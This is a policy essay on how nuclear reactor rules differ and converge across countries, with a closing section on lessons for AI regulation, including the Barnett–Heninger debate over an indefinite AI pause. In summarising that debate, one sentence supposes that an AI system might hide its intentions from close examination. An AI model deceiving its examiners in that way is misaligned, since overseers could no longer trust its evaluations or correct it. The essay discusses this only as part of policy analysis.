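When every country has the same rule, nobody can observe what happens without it. Countries can learn from each other when their rules differ. Finland's containments at Loviisa, for example, showed other owners of Soviet reactors that these reactors could have containments.

Differences between countries teach much less about meltdowns, because meltdowns are so rare. Suppose that half of the world's 440 reactors adopt a rule that halves the chance of a meltdown, while the rest continue at the past average of one per 6,700 reactor-years:

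Without the rule: 220 ÷ 6,700 = 0.033 meltdowns a year

With the rule: half of that, or 0.016 a year

It would take about 700 years for the gap between the two groups to stand out clearly from chance.

Other results come much faster. American operators now report about one incident per reactor every three months. If both groups reported at that rate, a 10 per cent difference between them would show up in about a year. A single construction project can reveal much of what a rule costs. Letting countries regulate differently is therefore a good way to find out which rules are expensive, though it provides very little evidence about whether a containment is strong enough.

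### Ten countries and one mistake

Differences also protect against a mistake that everyone shares. Imagine that ten countries each have to decide on a rule, and that a regulator makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time. If nine countries copy the tenth, there is a 30 per cent chance that all ten are wrong. If they decide independently, the chance is:

0.3^10 = 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

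| How the ten countries decide | All wrong | All right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copy one leader | 30% | 70% | 3 |
| Each copies one of three independent leaders | 2.7% | 34% | 3 |
| All decide independently | 0.0006% | 2.8% | 3 |

Countries that decide independently make just as many mistakes, three on average, but almost always at least one gets the answer right and at least one gets it wrong. Variation is better when the danger is an excessively strict rule, because one country that avoids it can show the others that reactors run well without it. But if the danger is leaving out an essential protection, one careless country may be enough to cause an accident that hurts everyone, so common rules are better.

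Real regulators are far from independent. They read the same studies, start from the same IAEA standards and often license the same designs. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten countries rely on the same source and so make the same choice, and a 90 per cent chance that they decide independently:

(0.1 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0.000006) = 0.03

The chance that all ten are wrong is now 3 per cent, about 5,000 times higher than the earlier 6 in a million. If Hanson is right that regulators mostly follow a shared elite opinion, it is closer to 30 per cent. Partial independence is still valuable, but it provides much less protection than full independence would.

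Copying can also reduce mistakes if the leading regulator knows more than the others. If ten small regulators would each be wrong half the time working alone, they would make five mistakes on average, compared with three if they all copied a leader that was wrong 30% of the time.

### Different needs

Countries also differ in how much they benefit from a reactor. At the death rates per unit of electricity given earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor prevents about 194 deaths a year if it replaces coal, 22 if it replaces gas and almost none if it replaces wind. A rule that delays the reactor by a year therefore does far more harm in a country that depends on coal. Its government could reasonably accept a slightly higher accident risk to get the reactor sooner, even if a country with plenty of wind and hydropower would not.

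### What neighbours stand to lose

The fallout from Chernobyl reached countries that had no say in Soviet rules. An accident can also damage the nuclear industry abroad by changing public opinion. Meserve describes every country's nuclear power as partly "hostage to safety performance elsewhere in the world". Germany received hardly any radiation from Fukushima, but decided within four months to give up its reactors.

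Countries new to nuclear power are a particular worry. In 2009 Meserve reported that about 60 countries without reactors had looked into nuclear power and as many as 20 were seriously interested. Nearly all lacked the specialists and institutions that established nuclear countries have. Yet the IAEA was spending only about 8 per cent of its regular budget on safety services such as voluntary inspections. A small regulator that wrote its own rules from scratch would probably miss hazards that larger regulators already knew about.

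Countries might also use lax rules to compete for investment. There is little evidence of this for large power stations, which have to be fairly near their customers. It is more likely with small reactors, because a developer can choose where to build the first one. Several American states have joined a lawsuit against federal licensing rules for advanced reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator highlights international collaboration on SMRs*. If they win, states might start to attract developers with easier rules.

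The most common argument for shared rules today is that they save money. If adapting a small reactor to one country's rules costs $200 million, a country that buys a single reactor pays all of it. Ten countries with the same rules could split the cost and pay $20 million each. Building the same design repeatedly also saves money. In World Nuclear News' *Canada-US-UK regulatory cooperation*, Diego Lisbona of ONR, the British regulator, cited an estimated 30 per cent benefit from repeating units at Hinkley Point C.

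Reactor designs would still need some changes between countries even if the rules were identical. Meserve points out that mains electricity runs at 60 cycles a second in the United States and 50 in Europe. This changes the size of the motors and the buildings that house them, so engineers have to redo their earthquake calculations.

### Which rules should be common?

A rough test is to let a country have a looser rule if:

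V > p × H

Here V is the yearly value of what other countries learn, p is the extra chance each year of a serious accident, and H is the harm the accident would do abroad. The formula leaves out the country's own gains and losses because its government can weigh those itself.

Let H be $100 billion, and take a country with ten reactors. These figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the rule. If the country leaves out containments, and this raises the chance of a large release by 1 in 20,000 per reactor each year, the expected harm to its neighbours is:

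10 × 1/20,000 × $100 billion = $50 million a year

Other countries would soon learn how much a containment costs, but they might wait centuries to learn whether reactors were safe enough without one. So V is probably well below $50 million.

If the country instead stops requiring some duplicate inspection records, and this raises the risk by 1 in 10 million, the expected harm is only $100,000 a year. If ten other countries copy the change and save $1 million a year each, V is $10 million, and the experiment is clearly worthwhile.

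| Rule | Harm abroad if one country is lax | What others learn | Common minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, emergency cooling, flood protection | Potentially very large | Costs soon, safety hardly ever | Yes |
| Independent regulator, reporting of incidents | Potentially large | Little | Yes |
| Workers' dose limits, ALARA | Almost none | Costs and doses within a few years | No |
| Hearings, licensing steps, paperwork | Usually small | Costs and delays within a few years | No |

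ALARA is a good candidate for letting countries differ. If the United States drops it and Europe keeps it, employers will soon see the effect on costs and doses, though any change in cancer rates will be too small to detect.

One weakness of the test is that the people who bear the extra risk may not benefit from what the world learns, so their governments may object even when V exceeds the expected harm.

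A stricter rule doesn't endanger anyone abroad, so the test supports a minimum standard but not a maximum. However, even with a minimum, a strict rule unique to one country could force manufacturers into an expensive redesign, as happened with the EPR.

### Enforcing a minimum

Europe already has common minimum rules, and governments there can set stricter ones. Elsewhere, nobody can enforce a common minimum. Meserve wanted the IAEA eventually to have the power to inspect reactors whenever it chose and to check whether national regulators were doing their job. The IAEA already has similar powers to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Giving it these powers over safety would require amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and in 2015 governments rejected a Swiss amendment that would have required much less of them.

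### The aviation model

Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts all or part of another's safety approval, would do more to reduce redesign. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Harmonising the Nuclear Licensing Process for Emerging Technologies* argues that nuclear regulators can learn from industries that have harmonised their rules. Carson and two colleagues support a multinational advisory panel based on lessons from transport in an article for *Nuclear Engineering International*.

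In aviation, the country where an aircraft is designed issues a type certificate to confirm that the design is safe. Other countries usually validate that decision, though they can ask for more data or refuse, as Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* (2026) explains. So a manufacturer normally needs one full review and several shorter ones.

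The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of every country copying one leader, as in the top row of the table of ten countries. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design, and regulators elsewhere had largely relied on its judgement, so its mistake spread to other countries.

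The other regulators had kept the right to disagree, though, and used it. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and Europe followed a day later, both before the FAA did. Afterwards European regulators delayed endorsing some American decisions and pressed for further design changes, which caused friction with the FAA. This slowed approvals but gave later designs a more independent check.

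Politics has also strained mutual recognition. In January 2026 President Trump said the United States was decertifying Bombardier's Global Express jets, and threatened to do the same to every aircraft made in Canada, until Canada certified four of the American company Gulfstream's models. More than 5,400 Canadian-made aircraft were in service on the American register. A White House official later said the threat covered only future deliveries, and an aviation specialist at McGill University said Canada had already certified two of the four models (Travel Tomorrow). Existing regulations do not seem to let the FAA withdraw a certificate for economic reasons. By mid-February Bombardier's chief executive expected Canada to approve the Gulfstream jets soon, according to Bloomberg's *Bombardier Sees Gulfstream Nod in Canada Soon After Trump Threat* (2026).

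Mutual recognition depends on regulators trusting that their foreign counterparts base decisions on safety alone. If countries began approving or rejecting aircraft to win trade disputes, other regulators would have good reason to recheck everything themselves.

Mutual recognition would be harder to apply to reactors than to aircraft. Airlines flew the 737 MAX so often that its fault came to light within two years of the aircraft entering service. A similar fault in a reactor's emergency cooling might stay hidden for decades. Governments can ground a foreign aircraft overnight, but they would find it much harder to shut down a reactor that supplies a tenth of their country's electricity. Countries also have less need for mutual recognition of reactors, which don't travel between countries as aircraft do.

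### Foreign reviews as evidence

Britain is trying a weaker arrangement, in which its regulators use foreign reviews but still make their own decision. Fingleton's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) complained in its interim report that British regulators rarely treated long-standing foreign practice as good practice. It also found that companies typically had to retest components in Britain even if a trusted foreign regulator had approved them. This fits the pattern at Hinkley Point C, where stricter foreign plants influenced ONR more than laxer ones did.

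In the final report, Fingleton wanted the government to direct ONR to use trusted foreign approvals as much as possible, with a "strong presumption" that ONR should concentrate on risks specific to Britain or the site. *Leveraging international regulators' assessments*, the policy of ONR, the Environment Agency and NRW, is more cautious. It says that British regulators can use foreign reviews as evidence but cannot simply adopt another regulator's decision, because international and British law require them to be independent.

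They decide how far to rely on a foreign review by asking how much of it they can see, how similar the other country's approach is to their own, and how important and novel the equipment is. Two cases from before the policy show how this works:

| | Fuel and control rods for Holtec's SMR-300 | Reactor building for GE Vernova's BWRX-300 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign evidence | American assessments and long use worldwide | A joint Canadian and American assessment |
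| Importance for safety | High | High |
| Novelty | Low | Moderate |
| British checks | Confirmed that the new reactor would keep the fuel within proven limits | Examined selected topics and held workshops with both foreign regulators |

This is a sensible compromise because it avoids repeating work on familiar equipment but keeps a second review for new designs, where a shared mistake is most likely. Regulators will also contact their foreign counterparts directly, instead of leaving the company to prove that a foreign review meets British expectations. But a company still can't be sure that a design approved in America will need no changes in Britain.

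The question about similar approaches could also discourage countries from relaxing their rules. If the NRC drops a requirement that Britain keeps, Britain may give the NRC's approvals less weight. At an IAEA meeting in September 2025, a representative of GE Vernova Hitachi asked how President Trump's orders would affect cooperation with countries that still had the old rules. The NRC's Mike King replied that the agency would try not to disrupt work already under way. Even if their own country relaxes its rules, exporters may keep designing to the stricter ones because they want to sell abroad.

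### Reviewing a design together

Regulators can also cooperate while reviewing a design. British regulators finished their review of the BWRX-300 in about 30 per cent less time by working with the Americans and Canadians, according to figures given at the same meeting. The estimate comes from one early-stage review, and the regulators were describing their own success.

It also took a long time to achieve. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator said the three countries began talking in pairs around 2008. King said technical staff were at first very cautious about trusting one another's opinions. The manufacturer also has to let the regulators share its commercial secrets. When someone asked whether one country might eventually accept another's licence, all the officials said each country would continue to make its own decisions.

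Jammal wanted partners with similar experience and warned that cooperation was not worthwhile if it slowed Canada down. This is a serious limitation because the countries that most need help are new to nuclear power, but experienced regulators save the most time by working with each other.

In 2022 the French, Finnish and Czech nuclear regulators began a joint early review of Nuward, a small French reactor, and the Polish, Swedish and Dutch regulators joined for the second phase. The six found that most of their differences came from guidance and how they applied requirements, rather than from the requirements themselves (World Nuclear News' *Second phase of Nuward review completed*). Rewriting treaties or national laws would therefore do little to help manufacturers. The regulators would have to agree on what their inspectors will accept, which is harder to write down.

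These reviews do not result in a licence. EDF reworked the Nuward design in 2024 after hearing from possible customers, so some of the early findings may no longer apply. Eight regulators are taking part in a third phase and should report by the end of 2026. Five regulators, including Ukraine's, have also examined the LDR-50, a Finnish heating reactor, without trying to reach a common position (World Nuclear News' *International safety assessments of Finnish, French SMRs*).

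### The IAEA's harmonisation programme

The IAEA launched its Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative in 2022. One of its original aims was an international review of reactor designs before national licensing (NucNet's *IAEA leads drive for increased regulatory harmonisation*, 2022). The initiative's results so far are more modest. By 2024 it had a six-step process for using another regulator's review, and in 2026 it added guidance, templates and questionnaires for following that process (IAEA's *Regulatory Cooperation Toolkit*). More than 25 countries took part in this second phase.

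The next stage is a Global Framework for Advanced Reactor Reviews. According to ONR (2026), its first technical document covers subjects such as safety classification, which caused some of the expensive changes to the EPR. Agreement between regulators on how to classify equipment would make a noticeable difference to manufacturers. But the framework will not be able to force a regulator to accept anything. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in 2024 that "we're not aiming at unison, as it's impossible", though he also thought that small reactors would fail commercially without some convergence.

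### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a limited setting in which companies can try a technology under different rules while a regulator watches. Works in Progress proposes letting each American state create one for nuclear power. The state would write most of the rules, but the NRC would still control containment and anything that might help spread nuclear weapons. Reactors might also have to be at least 100 miles inside the state's borders.

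This division roughly matches the V > p × H test, because it leaves states free only where a mistake would mostly hurt their own residents. The distance rule would exclude many states, though, because a state must be at least 200 miles across in every direction to have any land 100 miles from its border. Pennsylvania, for example, is only about 160 miles from north to south.

The federal government already has something similar. In 2025 the Energy Department chose ten companies for a pilot programme that authorises test reactors without an NRC licence, and aimed to have three reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026 (Nuclear News, *The progress so far*, 2025). By June one had done so, at a laboratory in Idaho (Richards, *US Nuclear Energy Project Tracker Update June 2026*, 2026). It ran at "zero power", producing almost no heat, so the test can check the physics of the core but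 provides very little information about cooling after shutdown.

Sandboxes are better at finding design faults and unnecessary costs than at measuring the risk of a meltdown. Ten reactors running for 20 years would provide 200 reactor-years of experience. Even if each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown each year, ten times the American regulator's goal, there would be an 82 per cent chance of no meltdown in that time.

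### Making operators pay for harm abroad

Another option is to let countries choose their own rules but make their reactor operators pay for any harm abroad. Under strict liability, an operator has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. If an accident would cause $100 billion of harm abroad, the fair price of insurance against foreign claims depends on the yearly risk:

1 in 10,000: $10 million a year

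1 in 100,000: $1 million a year

The operator of the riskier reactor would then have a reason to make it safer if that cost less than $9 million a year, and foreign governments would not need to specify how.

Jack Devanney, the critic of ALARA, has proposed a domestic version for the United States. According to Vernon's *What Would You Do?*, the plan would abolish the legal cap on operators' liability for an accident, require them to buy private insurance and fix the payment for each level of radiation exposure in advance. Claimants would not have to prove that radiation caused their particular cancer, as they would in an ordinary lawsuit, which nobody can do. But Devanney would pay only people whose exposure was above a threshold. Most people in a neighbouring country would probably receive small doses and get nothing, even though under the linear no-threshold model those doses could together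 cause many deaths.

An operator also can't pay more than it has. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it will spend too little on safety unless it has full insurance or a government guarantee. Insurers may refuse to cover such a large and rare loss, or charge far more than the fair price. International treaties already hold operators strictly liable, but they generally let governments cap the amount, and not every nuclear country has joined one. The Soviet Union had not joined one, and it paid other countries nothing for Chernobyl.

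Even unlimited liability would leave much of the harm that Meserve worries about uncompensated. Courts are unlikely to make a Japanese operator compensate German utilities for reactors that Germany's own parliament decided to close.

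## What does the nuclear record imply for AI and other high-stakes technologies?

Ordinary regulation slowed nuclear power for decades in countries that had other ways to make electricity, and it could slow AI too. Stopping AI everywhere would be much harder, because software is easy to copy and no other technology seems likely to bring the same benefits. So far, governments have loosened AI rules about as readily as they have tightened them.

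### The 2023 exchange over pausing AI

An open letter in March 2023, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. That autumn, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked whether such a pause would ever end. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as a system that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

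Barnett thought this could happen in any of these ways:

- Governments ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
- Governments adopt a short pause and keep extending it, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011.
- Regulators make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Barnett's example was American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because agencies could keep adding restrictions.

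Barnett expected that a pause meant to be short would continue by default. Companies would probably fail if they had to prove their systems safe before a government lifted the pause, because an AI might hide its intentions even from a close examination. Governments might also not dare to end the pause, because computers would keep improving in the meantime and AI might then advance very suddenly. But some moratoriums end quickly, including one of Barnett's own examples. Scientists adopted it in 1974 for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

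To keep a pause going for more than a few decades, Barnett argued, the world would probably need a global police state, mainly because AI keeps getting cheaper:

1. Training an AI as capable as a person might eventually take only about 10^24 calculations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023.
2. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. A ban that made chips 11 times as expensive might therefore buy only about a decade.
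3. Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations. One estimate, for computer vision, was that the number needed halved every nine months.
4. Any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich. Governments cannot even stop one another from becoming tax havens, for a much smaller reward.

The second and third trends together would undo the elevenfold increase in price much sooner than a decade:

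Cheaper computing: 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 halvings a year

Better methods: 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.3 halvings a year

An elevenfold increase is about 3.5 halvings, and 3.5 ÷ 1.7 = 2 years

Jeffrey Heninger replied that October in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, the AI Impacts essay that applied Lee's "regulatory ratchet" to reactors. Heninger imagined telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. Nuclear power looked like the future then, and in 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had expected reactors to supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000 (they supplied about 20 per cent). That person might therefore have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state. None of these happened. An ordinary agency made reactors too expensive to build, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

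Heninger thought AI could follow the same course as nuclear power. Training the best systems takes a lot of specialised hardware, which only a few companies can make. Most innovation comes from small clusters of skilled people, who don't simply move abroad when a government regulates them. If money and talent left AI for other industries, researchers would find better methods more slowly.

Heninger and Barnett disagreed less than they seemed to. According to Heninger, Barnett accepted that a regulatory ratchet might hold AI back for 50 years, and thought that only a pause of 1,000 years would need something more drastic. Heninger doubted that a police state would last that long either, since any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping. A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that governments would almost certainly drop a pause before they built a police state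 to enforce it.

(In 2025 Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and so now has a financial interest in the question.)

### What nuclear history supports

American nuclear power is a weaker example of a hidden ban than Barnett suggests. Safety rules caused perhaps half of the rise in costs, and utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s largely because they had overestimated demand for electricity. A regulatory ratchet on AI would have to overcome fast-growing demand. Germany turned a short pause into a permanent exit, but its parliament voted for the exit by a huge majority after decades of public opposition to nuclear power.

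Heninger is right that countries didn't need a police state to hold back nuclear power, but only some countries held it back. France built most of its reactors after 1978, and China is now building more than any other country. An AI pause would fail in the same way, with some countries largely giving up on the technology while others went ahead with it.

Heninger argued that American rules slowed reactor research worldwide, and offered as evidence that countries still build designs from before 1970. The basic types of reactor are that old, but the claim is misleading because the designs themselves have improved. The AP1000's maker estimates that it is a hundred times less likely to suffer core damage than the American plants of the 1970s.

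The claim that society carried on is true but leaves out a large cost. Reactors fell short of the 1973 forecast by about 36 per cent of American electricity in 2000, or 1,360 terawatt-hours. If coal had supplied all of that, at the average death rate given earlier:

1,360 × 24.6 = about 33,000 deaths a year

That figure far overstates the deaths caused by the rules, because they caused only part of the shortfall and coal did not fill all of it. But even a tenth of it would be more than 3,000 deaths a year, and hardly anyone blamed reactor rules for those deaths. The harm from delaying AI could be just as hard to see if, as Barnett expects, AI would speed up the search for cures.

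Even 50 years would be a long time to hold back something that keeps getting cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, it would halve 20 times in 50 years, and a training run that costs $100 million today would cost:

$100 million ÷ 2^20 = about $95

Heninger answers that progress slows when money and talent leave. This describes the nuclear industry well, since American builders lost their skills when orders stopped. It is less convincing for computer chips, which people would still buy for phones, games and scientific research.

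### How AI differs from nuclear power

| | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Billions of dollars for a large plant | Very high for the best models, but falling quickly for any given ability |
| Ease of copying | Each new plant takes years to build | Anyone who has the trained model can copy it |
| Suppliers | A few reactor companies | A few makers of advanced chips and a few leading developers |
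| Benefit forgone | Electricity, which other sources can supply | Possibly most intellectual work, with no close substitute |
| Harm abroad | Mostly falls with distance from the accident | Can be as bad on the other side of the world |
| Measuring risk | Doses in sieverts and calculated accident rates | No agreed unit |

AI is easier to regulate than most software because few suppliers make the advanced chips it uses. Several researchers have compared these chips to uranium, because both are physical goods that few organisations can produce. Girish Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and once someone releases a trained model, others can run it without the hardware that trained it.

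Easy copying also makes some mistakes harder for a regulator to correct. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC could order owners of old reactors to separate their cables, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule that is too weak may therefore do more lasting damage with AI than with reactors.

The size of AI's economic benefits makes a long international pause less likely. Heninger argued that officials could not distinguish AI's economic promises from the hype around other technologies, which was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the American elections of November 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) connects the fall with the prospect of a new Congress. Share prices fall for many reasons, but politicians almost certainly know how much money depends on AI.

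Measurement probably matters most for a ratchet. The NRC can compare a precaution's cost with $5,200 for each person-rem it averts, and so decide when to stop adding precautions. An AI regulator has no similar measure. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A cautious regulator could cite that uncertainty to justify almost any new requirement, which a company could then dispute on the same grounds.

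AI has a clear advantage over nuclear power in speed. The most expensive reactor rules arrived halfway through a ten-year construction project. Training a model takes months, so a developer can often meet a new requirement in its next model without redoing finished work.

### Gene-edited crops and challenge trials

Looser rules for gene-edited crops have spread to many countries. Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA, often without adding any from another species. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants came under a strict 2001 law on genetically modified organisms. The law predated the main editing methods, so it came to cover them without anyone having decided that they were dangerous.

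In 2015, by contrast, Argentina had begun to exempt edited crops that contain no foreign DNA. Brazil, Chile and Colombia soon adopted similar policies, and England passed its own law in 2023. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments provisionally agreed to exempt many edited plants from most of the older rules.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that only strict rules spread. Competition is probably one reason, since farmers sell the same crops in the same markets and suffer if their rivals have better seeds. Every harvest also provides evidence, whereas meltdowns are too rare to provide much. AI resembles crops in that countries compete strongly over it and ordinary faults come to light quickly, but it is closer to reactors when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

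In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. Researchers have run such trials for influenza and malaria, and the American drug regulator approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely on the evidence of one. AI Impacts therefore exaggerates when it claims that regulation has almost eliminated them. But the first Covid-19 challenge trial came too late to help with the first vaccines, because Britain approved it only in February 2021, when several were already in use.

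Some rough figures show what the delay may have cost. Suppose that a trial infected 100 young volunteers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and brought a vaccine forward by a single day. Covid was killing about 10,000 people a day at the end of 2020. If the extra day of vaccination prevented even 1 per cent of one day's deaths:

Expected deaths among volunteers: 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01

Deaths prevented: 10,000 × 1% = 100

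An official who allowed the trial would have been blamed if a volunteer had died, but nobody was blamed for the 100. The same imbalance in blame makes reactor rules hard to repeal. But this case isn't clearly a ratchet, because the caution was there from the start and did not build up rule by rule.

### What researchers have borrowed from nuclear history

Most comparisons of AI with nuclear technology concern weapons rather than power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the technology's early years, rivalry between great powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

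Hatz defends comparing AI with nuclear technology against the common objection that the two are too different, arguing that it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Failed policies can be useful too. In 1946 the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the offer as a plan to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that locked in one country's advantage would probably be refused for the same reason. Hatz's defence is reasonable, but the 43 works provide much less evidence than 43 independent studies would, because many of them draw on the same few events.

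Work on domestic safety rules is the newest part of this literature, and Hatz finds it "quite optimistic". Some researchers treat the NRC as a possible blueprint for an AI regulator. Others want developers to show in advance that their risks are below a set level, or to report accidents and near misses as nuclear operators do. Hatz's account of these proposals hardly mentions cost, which is a serious gap because American nuclear power is the best-known example of safety rules helping to make a technology unaffordable.

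*AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) credits the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 with letting companies develop reactors safely under one federal regulator, and recommends clear, central rules for AI. A single regulator spares companies from 50 sets of state rules. But the regulator under the 1954 act also had to promote reactors, a conflict of interest that an AI regulator would need to avoid.

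The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich is more cautious about using nuclear history as a model. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that governments adopted the controls on nuclear weapons that they could agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones.

### Relaxing reactor rules to power AI

AI is also affecting nuclear rules directly, because data centres need so much electricity. In *Fission for Algorithms*, an AI Now Institute report, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn that governments are weakening reactor safety to meet this demand. AI companies have asked for between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor provides about one gigawatt, so the top figure would require about 50 new reactors, and large reactors often take 10 to 20 years to develop.

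Guerra and Khlaaf defend both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and argue that critics have cherry-picked studies. They also object to companies using AI to draft licensing documents, because engineers write these documents partly to work out why a plant is safe, and a small mistake could have terrible consequences. They add that if fast-tracking led to an accident, the public might stop trusting nuclear power.

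Their point about timing is very strong, since no change to radiation rules could produce 50 reactors by 2028. Their account of the cause is less convincing, because opponents of ALARA petitioned the NRC in 2015, long before the boom in data centres, and the NRC's 2026 proposal kept the linear model. Their worry about the regulator's independence is better supported, because the White House now reviews the NRC's rules and the president has dismissed a commissioner.

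### Have AI rules behaved like a ratchet?

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | Tighter |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act comes into force, with most duties starting later | Tighter |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser |
| August 2025 | Colorado postpones its 2024 law on high-risk AI | Looser |
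| September 2025 | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Tighter |
| July 2026 | The European Union postpones its rules for high-risk AI | Looser |
| July 2026 | The same European law bans two more uses of AI | Tighter |

The European Union has delayed some of its AI rules and loosened another. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but only to take measures that support that understanding.

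But the National Law Review warns companies not to treat the law as a general pause. From 2 December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Congress may loosen state AI rules and tighten federal ones at the same time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal that one safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this bill would also override state laws, but would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The company could challenge the decision in court.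 Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which Smith thinks could bring tougher federal oversight, though states will probably go on making their own rules.

AI regulation does not look like a ratchet so far, but its record is too short to rule one out. Most of the rules that governments relaxed had not yet taken effect, so few companies had paid to comply and no official could be blamed for an accident that the rule would have prevented. Biden's order was also unusually easy to cancel because Congress had not made it law. American reactor rules were loose in their first decade too, and tightened most after public hearings, a fire and a meltdown. We will have much better evidence once we see how governments respond to the first major AI accident and whether they later reverse any of those measures.

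Common international principles for AI are at an early stage. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good.

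These four aims resemble the duties in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which were so general that almost every nuclear country joined. A government could accept all four aims without changing any of its rules. The standards that the AI Security Institute plans to publish may matter more, if they are precise enough for one country to check whether another is meeting them.

### Expiry dates, triggers and outcomes

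An expiry date is the most direct protection against a ratchet, because a rule lapses unless someone acts to keep it. The danger is that useful rules lapse as well. Suppose that rules expire every five years, and that legislators renew a useful rule 90 per cent of the time and a useless one 50 per cent. The chance that each lasts beyond 20 years is:

Useful rule: 0.9^4 = 66%

Useless rule: 0.5^4 = 6%

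The expiry dates remove almost all the useless rules but also a third of the useful ones. If there are equal numbers of each, this does more harm than good when the benefit of a useful rule is more than about 2.7 times the burden of a useless one. Expiry dates therefore make sense for reporting forms but not for protections against catastrophe. Companies might also delay an expensive precaution if they expect the rule requiring it to lapse.

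Reviewing a rule is safer than letting it expire, because the rule stays in force while officials reconsider it. But a review may not loosen the rule. The AI Act requires officials to keep its list of banned uses under review, and the first change to the list made it longer. The ICRP's 2007 review did not loosen its dose limits either. A better review clause would specify in advance what evidence would justify loosening or tightening the rule.

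A trigger goes further and changes a rule automatically when a specified event occurs. Under the European Commission's plan for the AI Act, rules for high-risk systems would have started 6 or 12 months after the technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* by the law firm CMS. The final law set fixed dates instead, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. Fixed dates are easier to plan for and stop anyone from delaying the rules by dragging out work on the standards.

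Numerical triggers can become outdated even if nobody changes them. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If better methods halve the calculations needed for a given level of performance every nine months, then after three years a developer could stay just under the threshold and match an earlier model trained with 16 times as many calculations. The rule would be much weaker, just as inflation reduced the real value of the NRC's $1,000 per person-rem. The nine-month figure comes from computer vision and is very uncertain, but the number of calculations needed will almost inevitably fall.

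Outcome-based rules, which set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it, would avoid this problem if anyone could measure the outcome. British reactor regulation works roughly this way, though Hinkley Point C shows that compliance can still be very expensive. Requiring proof that an AI system is safe might amount to the indefinite ban that Barnett predicted, because nobody yet knows how to prove it. For now it is more practical to require specific precautions, such as outside testing, incident reports and a reliable way to shut a system down.

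Barnett preferred compulsory liability insurance and licensing for powerful AI systems over a long pause. Insurance has the same limit for AI as for reactors, because the worst disasters could cost more than companies and insurers can pay. Licensing is an odd choice for someone worried about a ratchet, since the American nuclear ratchet developed through licensing. Licensing could still work if the law limited when the regulator may add requirements.

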